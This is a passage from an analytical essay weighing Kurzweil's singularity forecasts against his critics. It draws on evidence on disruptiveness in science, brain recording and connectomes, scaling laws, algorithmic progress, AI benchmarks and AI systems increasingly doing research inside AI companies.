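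A paper with no references has no B or R, so a single citation gives it the maximum score of 1. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found that a bug in plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from the published histogram. When they removed these papers, the decline almost disappeared. The decline for patents also shrank, but by less. They checked 100 papers that their own database listed as having no references, and 93 did have some. They think the decline mostly reflects better record-keeping.

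Park, Leahey and Funk (2025), in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, replied that the critics had used a worse database. It included editorials, obituaries and 456 *For Dummies* guides, which nobody would expect to cite earlier research. The original database contained 48 of the 100 papers and had recorded the references of 45 of those correctly. Park and colleagues also ran the critics' own regression, with its correction for papers without references, on the original data. The index still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between an average paper and a Nobel-winning one.

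Some decline remains after the correction, and Park and colleagues count nearly 100 studies that find one. But the remaining decline is far smaller than the widely reported one, in which uncorrected averages fell by at least 0.36 in the fields for which the 2023 paper gave figures. Several studies also found the opposite trend in young fields, including AI, where papers were becoming more disruptive.

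For a forecast, the number of disruptive papers matters more than their share. According to the 2023 paper, this number stayed nearly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. Missing references could also distort that count. If the count is accurate, the growth in effort has not increased the rate of breakthroughs, which has stayed steady, as in the simplest Poisson example.

### Recording and mapping brains

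Researchers have also measured trends in brain research, the critics' main example. In 2011, the year of Allen and Greaves's essay, Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording collected 56 studies published over five decades and found that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years. At that pace, recording all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would have taken another two centuries.

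Progress has since been faster. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review attempts to build a working computer model of a whole brain. They estimate that the data rate of the best recordings, counting both the number of neurons and the sampling speed, has risen about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling roughly every two and a half years. Researchers can now follow about a million neurons in a mouse's cortex by making them glow when they are active. But this method takes about one to thirty images a second, too few to catch many individual nerve impulses, and a million neurons are only about 1 percent of those in the mouse's brain. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. The closest recordings cover about 80 percent of a larval zebrafish's brain and half of a roundworm's neurons.

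A wiring map, or connectome, shows which neurons connect to which. To make one, researchers cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometers thick, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice.

| Map | Year | Neurons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | 1986 | About 300 | Nervous system, combined from several animals |
| Human temporal cortex | 2024 | About 16,000 | One cubic millimeter, less than a millionth of the brain |
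| Adult fruit fly | 2024 | About 139,000 | Whole brain of one female |
| Mouse visual cortex | 2025 | About 120,000 | One cubic millimeter, 0.2 percent of the brain |

Mapping the worm took 15 years. The team's computer had 64 kilobytes of memory, which was too little for the job, so the team traced the neurons on printed photographs with colored pens. Software now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. As a result, the cost per neuron fell from about $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. The mammalian maps are less finished than they appear in the table. People have fully checked only 104 neurons in the human sample and a small fraction of the neurons in the mouse sample.

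The largest complete map of an adult brain grew about 460-fold in the 38 years between the worm's and the fly's, doubling every 4.3 years on average. Extending that rate would put a complete human map shortly after 2100, but this estimate is unreliable because it rests on two points and most of the progress came in the last few years. Cost is a better guide. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace than those of a small fish. Zanichelli and colleagues think that mapping a mammal's whole brain is difficult but faces no fundamental barrier, because there is no time limit on imaging a dead brain. Recording every neuron in a living brain may run into physical limits.

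### From a map to a working model

The roundworm is the best test of whether such data produce understanding. Allen and Greaves argued that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. Biologists have had a nearly complete diagram of the worm's nervous system since 1986, but nobody has built a model that reproduces the full range of its behavior.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, can produce basic crawling. Its simulated neurons drive a simulated worm body, but what the body senses does not yet feed back to the neurons. BAAIWorm, a model from 2024, includes that feedback and reproduces the worm's zigzag path towards food. OpenWorm still does not learn from experience, which the real worm does with its 300 neurons.

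The wiring map leaves out much of what determines a neuron's behavior. It shows which cells connect, but little about how strong each connection is or which chemicals it uses. In one experiment, researchers activated the worm's neurons with light and measured the responses across 23,433 pairs of neurons. The signals often took paths that the map did not predict, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they do not touch. The worm has more than 300 small proteins that can act as such signals. As the complexity brake predicts, biologists found more that a model might have to include as they looked more closely at the simplest well-studied nervous system.

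Other results suggest that a model can leave most of this out. Simple models built from the fruit fly's connectome correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. A model based on the wiring of one zebrafish matched how neurons in 20 other fish responded to eye position. Predicting the activity of a whole brain is harder than modeling these particular circuits. Researchers trained a neural network on recordings of about 70,000 neurons in one zebrafish, and its forecasts became worse the further ahead they went. Adding data from two more fish did not help.

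Zanichelli and colleagues call the step from structure to function an unsolved problem. They also regard which biological details matter as an open question, since the candidates include the brain's non-neuronal cells, hormones and the rules by which connections change. They plan to answer it in worms, flies and fish, where scientists can measure nearly everything, and to apply what they learn to mammals.

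Computing power is no longer the main obstacle. The report's estimate for a mouse is between 300,000 and 4 million operations per second for each neuron. If human neurons needed no more than that, a human brain would take between 3 × 10¹⁶ and 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, roughly 3 to 30 times Kurzweil's figure of 10¹⁶. If computing costs fall exponentially, that difference amounts to a few years. Several groups have already simulated networks of highly simplified neurons approaching the size of a human brain, but they lacked the measurements needed to make such a network behave like any brain.

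Nobody can plot growth in understanding of the brain alongside growth in data. Myers complained in 2010 that Kurzweil had no way to measure how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning it. Allen and Greaves had no such measure either, and the field still lacks agreed tests for a good brain model. Slow progress could also reflect a lack of effort more than low research productivity. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 when related fields are included. Nobody can calculate their productivity without a unit for measuring their output.

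### How much the genome specifies

Kurzweil has a separate reason for thinking the task is manageable. The human genome has three billion pairs of chemical letters. Each pair holds two bits, for a total that he rounds to about 800 million bytes. The genome is full of repetition, so he estimates it would compress to 50 million bytes. He assigns half of that to the brain, which is 25 million bytes, or about a million lines of code.

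In August 2010 Kurzweil presented this calculation with his forecast that the brain would be reverse-engineered. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), a post on Skepticblog, gives the forecast date as 2030.

Myers objected to the calculation itself. "The genome is not the program; it's the data," he wrote in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. He argued that the program is development, in which billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. A modeler who started from the genome would have to simulate that whole process. He gave the example of RHEB, a protein with only 184 building blocks. Biologists could not infer its role from its sequence and had to work it out by experiment, because the role depends on how RHEB affects several other proteins.

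Kurzweil answered that he had used the genome only to put a limit on the complexity of the brain's design, and had never proposed to build a brain from it. The brain has many more connections than the genome has letters, which he explained by repetition. The cerebellum, which helps to control movement, repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times, and the cortex repeats a more complicated module about a billion times. He used the argument again in 2011, when Allen and Greaves wrote that every neural structure was unique. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints his reply that such a design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes to specify, and that "the brain cannot have more design information than the genome". Learning adds more information, but he pointed out that AI systems can learn as well.

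Myers compared this to counting the transistors in a processor and concluding that all the software it runs must be simple. He also denied that the modules are interchangeable. Neurons of the same type differ in shape and connections, the genome does not list those differences, and a brain made of identical copies would not work.

In information theory, the complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A billion digits of pi look random but are simple in this sense, because a few lines of code can print them. Kurzweil is right that a large, intricate brain can also have a short description. But the length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. The genome runs on a fertilized egg, in a womb, under the laws of chemistry, and an engineer who wanted to use the 25 million bytes would have to supply all of that too. Myers is therefore right that the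 genome alone sets no limit on the code a computer would need.

Even if Kurzweil's limit were correct, it would not support a date. Twenty-five million bytes are 200 million bits, which allow 2^200,000,000 different programs, and the length of the right one is not enough to estimate how long finding it would take. His estimate is a reason to think that human-level AI does not need trillions of lines of handwritten code. He still needed an argument about the speed of discovery, for which he relied on exponential growth in brain research.

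Myers ended with his own prediction that by 2020 nobody would be able to enter an unknown protein sequence into a computer and get back a complete account of what the protein does. He was right, but he had also listed protein folding, the way a sequence determines a protein's shape, as a problem that had to be solved first. In November 2020, DeepMind's program AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments could. It had learned from known examples, without a complete theory of how proteins fold.

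### How the forecasts for the brain have fared

Kurzweil predicted in 2005 that effective models of the whole brain would exist by the mid-2020s. That forecast has failed by a wide margin, since no such model exists even for a mouse. In 2010 he predicted that scientists would understand the brain's basic principles of operation by 2030, which is vague enough that somebody may claim success. If it means a model that explains how a human brain perceives, remembers and decides, four more years will almost certainly not be enough.

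Others shared his optimism. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said it would be possible to simulate a human brain within ten years. The Human Brain Project, which grew out of his plans, ran from 2013 to 2023 on a budget of about 600 million euros, roughly two thirds of it from the European Union. It produced brain atlases and shared software but did not simulate a human brain.

Kurzweil's predictions about the tools of brain research held up better. The data rate of recordings has risen exponentially, and the cost of tracing a neuron has fallen at an exponential rate too. Much of the saving in tracing came from AI software, an example of one information technology speeding up another. Allen and Greaves had written that his timetable would require a massive acceleration in brain science. Recording did accelerate, from doubling every seven years to doubling every two and a half (though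 the two figures measure slightly different things), but understanding of the brain did not keep up.

Their pessimism about the brain has therefore held up much better than his optimism. The evidence for the brake itself is weaker. Research on the worm fits it well, but the successes with simple fly models count against it. Fourteen years of slow progress by a small field also don't show whether the task keeps getting harder or was simply very hard from the start.

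How much this matters for Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 dates depends on whether AI needed the brain as a model. In his 2011 reply, Kurzweil said he wanted brain research to supply methods that would speed up AI, but acknowledged that much of AI had progressed "without significant insight" into how the brain performs similar functions.

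## What drove AI progress after 2011

In the 2011 exchange, Kurzweil looked to brain research for the software and his critics saw no quick route to it, but AI then progressed rapidly without using the brain as a model. Four changes of method stand out: deep neural networks trained on graphics chips, a network design called the transformer, pre-training on very large amounts of text, and reinforcement learning for reasoning.

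### Four changes of method

A neural network learns by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units, and a deep network has many layers of units. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a deep network, later known as AlexNet, in ImageNet, a yearly contest in recognizing objects in photographs. They had trained it for about a week on two graphics cards made for video games. The winning error rate had fallen from 28 percent in 2010 to 26 percent in 2011, and AlexNet cut it to about 15 percent. At the earlier pace, that drop would have taken more than four years, although two contests are too few to establish a trend.

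A close observer could have anticipated this. In August 2011, two months before Allen and Greaves's essay, a Swiss team's deep network made about half as many errors as people did when identifying traffic signs in photographs. The team had also used graphics cards, and the training method dated from the 1980s. The layout of such networks came partly from brain research, going back to recordings from the visual cortex of cats around 1960. But that research contributed a single idea about wiring, without a general theory of vision.

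In 2017, neural networks for language were usually LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which read a text one word at a time. That year a team at Google published the transformer, which takes in a whole passage at once and calculates how much each word should affect the interpretation of every other word. The team wanted to improve machine translation and to keep many processors working at once. They took the calculation, called "attention", from earlier translation software, not from psychology. Neither Kurzweil nor his critics had described anything like the transformer in 2011. Its importance was hard to see even in 2017, because it improved translation scores only modestly.

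From 2018, developers trained transformers on general text before adapting them to particular tasks. Google's BERT learned to fill in missing words, and OpenAI's GPT models learned to predict the next one. BERT needed further training for each task and could not write a coherent paragraph, as *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) recalls. By 2020, GPT-3 could attempt many tasks after seeing a few examples in its prompt. Forecasters had more to go on here than with the other changes, because researchers had found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as networks and datasets grow. A 2022 version of this scaling law is

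L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the error in predicting the next word, N is the number of adjustable connection strengths, D is the amount of training text and E is the error that remains however large N and D become. The other letters are constants fitted to data. Researchers found the law by measuring networks, without any theory of human thought. It predicts how well a larger model will guess words, but not which tasks the model will then be able to do.

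Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding good results instead of showing it correct answers. It draws on psychology experiments on how animals learn from rewards. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained this way to work through long chains of reasoning before answering. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent of the problems in a hard American school mathematics contest, while its earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent.

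Reinforcement learning was decades old by then. Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, suggests that it had not worked on language models sooner because a system that never succeeds gets no reward to learn from. Pre-trained models first had to become good enough to solve some of the problems unaided. The change of 2024 therefore depended on years of scaling, whereas the simple Poisson example assumes independent discoveries.

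Any such list is partly subjective. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* counts at least four changes of dominant method between 2018 and 2026 for language models alone. One is the use of human feedback to teach models to follow instructions, which others might call a refinement.

### Whether a science of cognition had to come first

AI advanced without the deep understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves had thought necessary, which brain research did not provide. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 5 had scored 42 out of 42 on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The company graded the answers itself after the contest, so the result is unofficial. Nobody had to work out how mathematicians think to build the model.

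The premise has turned out to be false for a large part of cognitive work. But it concerned human-level AI, which no system has reached yet. Someone could still argue that the missing abilities require a theory of cognition even though the others did not. Nobody has shown this, and anyone arguing it would have to say which abilities those are and why they differ.

Cannon was right in October 2011 that AI could advance without such understanding, though he expected progress to come from brain scans, which none of the four methods used. Kurzweil was right that growing computing power would help produce the software, but mostly because it made up for much of the knowledge that he and his critics thought necessary, a reason he had not emphasized. The weaker form of the objection has held up better, since AI did need new methods and nobody in 2011 could have said when they would arrive.

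### Separating ideas from computation

Developers also used far more computation every year, which makes it harder to tell how much those methods contributed. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation a newer method needs to match an older result. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Hernandez and Brown retrained image-recognition networks and found that matching AlexNet took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012. They also quote Katja Grace's 2013 review of progress in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. Grace found that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as those from hardware and had followed a fairly smooth curve.

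Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made a similar estimate for text. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known size, amount of training data and prediction error on standard texts. They multiplied N and D in the scaling law above by factors that grow by a constant percentage each year, as if better methods made every network and dataset larger than it really was. They tested about 90 versions of this formula on models left out of the fit. In their preferred version, the computation needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. Growth in computation contributed more to the total improvement than better methods did.

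The smoothness that makes this result seem to favour extrapolation is built into the formula, which allows only for steady progress over time. Versions of the formula in which the benefit of scale differed between designs predicted the omitted models almost as well. The formula also assumes that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concedes that this is clearly false and cites a critic who says the true rate of progress could be as much as nine times slower.

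A later study, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with benchmarks, which are standard tests of what models can do. A single benchmark is useful only for a short time, because early models all fail it and later ones all pass. Ho and colleagues put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale by fitting

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

to 1,324 results. Here C is a model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (no longer the amount of data) and α describes how sharply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent.

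To separate the effect of methods from that of computation, one study compared models of different sizes within three families from Meta, each built with one recipe. Within a family, any difference in capability should come from computation. Improvement beyond that comes from better methods or data, which cut the computation needed for a given capability about sixfold a year, though estimates from the three families ranged from almost no reduction to fiftyfold. On the central estimate, capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better methods and data would have produced about 0.3 of that, slightly more than half, at constant computation. The 2024 study had attributed the larger share to computation.

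The term "algorithmic progress" may be misleading if much of that progress came from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in September 2026, describes an experiment that took one public training recipe and one public collection of text from each year between 2019 and 2025 and combined them. Newer data reduced the computation needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Much of the work on data was more careful filtering of web pages, which seems like routine refinement.

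But the models were small, and small models probably benefit more from clean data. Dwarkesh Patel also points out that the recipes may have helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a test on small models cannot detect.

The table compares these results with two others. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. The last row is Anson Ho's best guess.

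| What newer methods had to match | Period | Yearly reduction in computation |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet's accuracy on photographs | 2012 to 2019 | 1.7-fold |
| Error in predicting standard texts | 2012 to 2023 | 2.8-fold |
| GPT-2's error in predicting text | 2019 to 2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Scores on ten easy tests, small models | 2019 to 2025 | 1.6-fold |
| Capability across 38 benchmarks | To 2025 | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
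| Capability, counting all training | Recent years | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

Over ten years, a 1.6-fold yearly gain compounds to about a hundredfold, and a tenfold yearly gain compounds to ten-billion-fold. The rate of algorithmic progress is therefore a much less reliable basis for a forecast than the price of hardware. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a similarly wide range of published estimates, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

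The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used to train the most demanding models has grown about fivefold a year. The amount of computation a dollar buys has recently grown only about 1.5-fold a year, so cheaper computing accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth on a logarithmic scale. The rest came mainly from larger budgets and longer training runs. AI progress has depended heavily on computation, as Kurzweil expected, but most of the increase in computation did not come from the improvement in price-performance that he extrapolated.

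### A few large ideas behind a smooth curve

These yearly rates don't show whether progress came in many small steps or a few large ones. To find out, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small transformers, changed one component at a time and measured how much more computation each network needed to reach the same error. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. The savings also overlapped. Multiplied together, they came to a factor of 21.7 relative to an LSTM, but the improvements used in combination saved only a factor of 7.9. Even after adding estimates for changes they had not tested, the researchers could explain a factor of less than 100, while the rate in the 2024 study implied a total of 22,000 by 2023.

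They found a likely explanation by repeating the comparison at several sizes. A transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower error, which takes a larger network. Extrapolating this trend to the scale of 2023, they estimate that the switch to transformers cuts the computation needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between network size and training data, which developers adopted after 2022, cuts it by a further factor of 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. The product is about 3,360, and the first two changes account for 88 percent of it on a logarithmic scale.

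Such a pattern can produce a smooth curve from a single discovery. Suppose the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows as C^γ, where C is now the computation used in training. If C grows 4.1-fold a year, as it did for notable models, the advantage grows by a factor of 4.1^γ a year even without another discovery. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that factor at 1.63, which corresponds to γ of about 0.35. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is zero if they compare the same series of models with an ordinary transformer instead of an LSTM.

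A forecaster who extended the curve after 2017 would have done well for years, because the transformer kept yielding gains as budgets grew. But the curve would not have shown when the next idea of that size would come. Gundlach and colleagues therefore describe progress as "more punctuated than smooth exponential trends would suggest". If computation stopped growing, much of the measured algorithmic progress would stop too. Cunningham and colleagues also consider this dependence important, since shortages of power or capital, or slow economic growth, may limit future computation.

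The evidence for this account is suggestive but thin. The study extends its results to more than 10,000 times the computation used in its largest experiments, which Anson Ho calls "heroically extrapolating". Its first version put the total at 6,930, about twice the revised figure, and its analysis ends in 2023, before reasoning models. But the two main changes still accounted for most of the gains when the researchers varied the difference between the two scaling curves by 25 percent.

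The earlier Poisson example assumed an invented rate of one change of method per decade. The record since 2011 suggests a rough replacement of one every 3.75 years, based on four changes in fifteen years. At that rate, the chance of at least three more between 2026 and 2045 rises from 30 percent to 88 percent. The chance of at least five more is 57 percent, and of at least ten more about 3 percent. However, the four changes were chosen in hindsight, from a period when spending on AI rose enormously, and their rate does not show how many more are needed.

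### Capability before and after 2024

Epoch AI continuously updates the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from different benchmarks on a common scale. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimates that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, but describes scores from before 2023 as uncertain. The acceleration roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models.

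A forecast that missed this change would have been too low. GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023, so at 8 points a year the best model of September 2026 would have scored about 154. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 167, according to Epoch AI's page on the model. The forecast would have been only about ten months late, since the table in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* shows that Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154 in November 2025. The error grows over longer periods, because a target twenty years away at 8 points a year is less than eleven years away at 15.

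METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, uses a more intuitive unit, the time skilled people take to complete a task. It times them on a set of mostly software tasks. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, at which the model succeeds in half its attempts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reports that the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 but every 89 days since 2024. It was an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected recent values downward by up to 20 percent.

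By May 2026, METR's test set had too few long tasks to measure the newest models precisely. METR could say only that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours from there would take seven more doublings, which would be complete around the end of 2027 at the faster rate and around the end of 2029 at the slower one. The dates are only about two years apart, provided that one of the two rates continues.

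However, multiplying the time a task takes people by the same factor may not always make it harder by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, allowing the relationship between human time and difficulty to curve. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, so moving from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models moved through that easier range between 2023 and early 2025. Some of the apparent acceleration in METR's series may therefore come from measuring progress in human time.

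Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for acceleration on four measures by fitting eight kinds of curve to earlier data and checking how well each predicted later models. On the capabilities index, METR's horizons and a mathematics index, a pair of straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the others. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain. The eight kinds of curve included a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, as a literal mathematical singularity would.

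Kurzweil's supporters can interpret these data as an example of his chain of S-curves. Capability kept growing through a change of method, and since 2024 the index has again risen at a nearly constant rate. Software therefore has at least one measured succession of the kind Kurzweil had documented only for hardware. But critics can answer that the slope doubled when a new method arrived, and that nobody could have predicted the new slope from the earlier points. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a forecast based on data up to September 2024 slightly underestimates the following year's progress.

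The critics' reading is correct only if the slope really changed and reinforcement learning caused the change. Both are likely but not certain. Ho and colleagues date the break to April 2024, several months before the first reasoning model. When they tried their method on artificial data with no acceleration, they still detected one 38 percent of the time. Epoch AI adds that developers made several related changes within a few months, including letting models use more computation while answering, so reinforcement learning may not be the only cause.

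Even if the critics are right about the cause, they expected progress to fall behind the trend, and an unforeseen method instead pushed it ahead. This supports their claim that curves cannot predict when breakthroughs will happen, but not their belief that the singularity is very far off. The trends look useful for forecasts of a year or two, but over the nineteen years to 2045, another change of slope in either direction could move a predicted date by a decade.

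### A sudden rise on one test

ARC-AGI-3 shows how abrupt progress can look on a single benchmark. The test consists of small interactive games without instructions, so the player must work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 percent when the test was released in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, which *From BERT to Frontier Agents* describes as a roughly fourfold jump. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September with the same standard software around the model.

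This rise looks much less sudden under the formula that links scores to capability. The formula implies that α(C − D), a model's advantage over the test, equals ln(score / (1 − score)). This advantage was about −5.3 in March, −0.8 in late July and 0.5 in early September, so it grew by roughly one unit a month in both periods. Three points are very few, and nobody has shown that the formula suits this test. Still, a score can stay near zero for years while ability rises steadily, then climb from failure to success within months.

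The software around a model also affects its score. On the day Astra scored 62.7 percent, it scored 99.9 percent with a setup that used OpenAI's own tools for managing what the model keeps in memory. Comparing scores from different setups over time would mix improvements in the model with improvements in its tools.

### What the tests leave out

Epoch AI's fourth measure, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on. There were also few results from before reasoning models, so Epoch might have missed a change. But the three measures that did accelerate mostly cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. That makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning but unrepresentative of work in which success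 is hard to define.

The index also doesn't show how far AI is from human level, because no point on the scale marks that level. *General capability*, a forum post, compares the index's points to IQ points, since a statistical model sets their spacing and equal steps need not be equal gains in ability. People also write new benchmarks with existing models in mind, so the tests partly reflect what those models happen to do. These indices hardly cover the artistic, physical and emotional abilities that Kurzweil expects a machine to have by 2029.

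METR tried to include less tidy work by adding much longer tasks, and some that require judgement, in its update of 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. These results show a gap on open-ended work, though one round of tests cannot show how fast it is closing.

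The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap between benchmark results and real work is widening. He says internal records from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark horizons suggest. The length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80 percent success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This record covers only four months at one company, but it reflects the kind of work that the benchmarks were meant to represent.

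Other internal data point towards faster progress. METR examined Anthropic's records between August and October 2026 and found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that this figure, too, covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful from the public version. Epoch's index for publicly released models shows no such change. It rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 in August 2025 and Astra.

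Unreleased models may explain part of the difference. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress, but argues that the internal models rule this out. METR attributes most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, which was not a factor in the previous decade's trends.

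## AI systems as researchers

Allen and Greaves treated scientific discovery as a human cognitive act, so they saw little reason to expect faster computers to speed it up. Researchers take decades to train, each can master only a small specialty, and they can't be copied. The complexity brake depends partly on those limits. A machine that made discoveries would escape most of them, because its owner could run thousands of copies and add more as chips got cheaper. More computing would then produce more discovery, as it does in Kurzweil's model.

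AI systems working as researchers could have a large effect on a forecast for 2045. If methods change roughly once every 3.75 years, the chance of at least ten more changes between 2026 and 2045 is about 3 percent. If AI systems doubled that rate, the chance would be about 56 percent.

But AI could take over most of the work in a laboratory without doubling the rate of discovery. Suppose that a share s of research time goes to work that AI makes k times faster. Research as a whole then speeds up by a factor of

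1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

If programming and running experiments take 60 percent of research time and AI does them ten times faster, research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did them instantly, the factor would be only 2.5, because people would still need the other 40 percent for choosing questions and interpreting results. If progress depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, faster programming may not help at all.

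Routine work and new ideas are hard to separate completely. AlexNet combined a training method from the 1980s with graphics cards, and its developers had to run the experiment to learn how well the combination worked. Where researchers find ideas by trying many things, machines that only run experiments will still speed up discovery.

### Routine work inside the companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced on 6 September that the company had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its research organization also uses AI agents, which are systems that work through a task in many steps. By mid-August it was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from agents for every workday of human labor. Before June the agents had worked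 fewer hours than the people.

The agents still needed a lot of help. People stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. It also found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, but this is weak evidence about who does the planning, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while the code for an experiment may run to thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is more informative. According to Fortune (2026), the company's next goal is to build, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that could set its own research questions.

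Anthropic grades its work on a scale from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL4, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that this level covered 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, where AI does at least large portions of a task under close direction. None of the measured work was at AL5.

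Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from internal records and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. A model may misjudge how much models contribute, but a constant bias alone would not explain such a steep rise.

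Neither company's figures show how much faster research is advancing. In July 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 was "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. It also found that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for dramatic AI-driven acceleration, roughly a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is close to a doubling, but the estimate applies only to tasks that are easy to check.

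Surveys of staff are even less reliable. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model users provided little evidence about overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially long before it can do all of it.

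### Hard problems that people pose

AI systems have become very good at the many research problems that come with a clear question and a way to recognize the answer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a test in which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from about 20 percent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. By September 2026, AI systems had also solved every problem in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of research-level mathematics questions. The people who wrote the questions already knew the answers, so the results show great skill but do not add to mathematics.

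Cunningham and colleagues report that AI agents have recently surpassed the best results people had achieved on some optimization problems, where the aim is to improve a measurable score. Recent models also generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours for such a problem, though the models seldom succeed at complex debugging.

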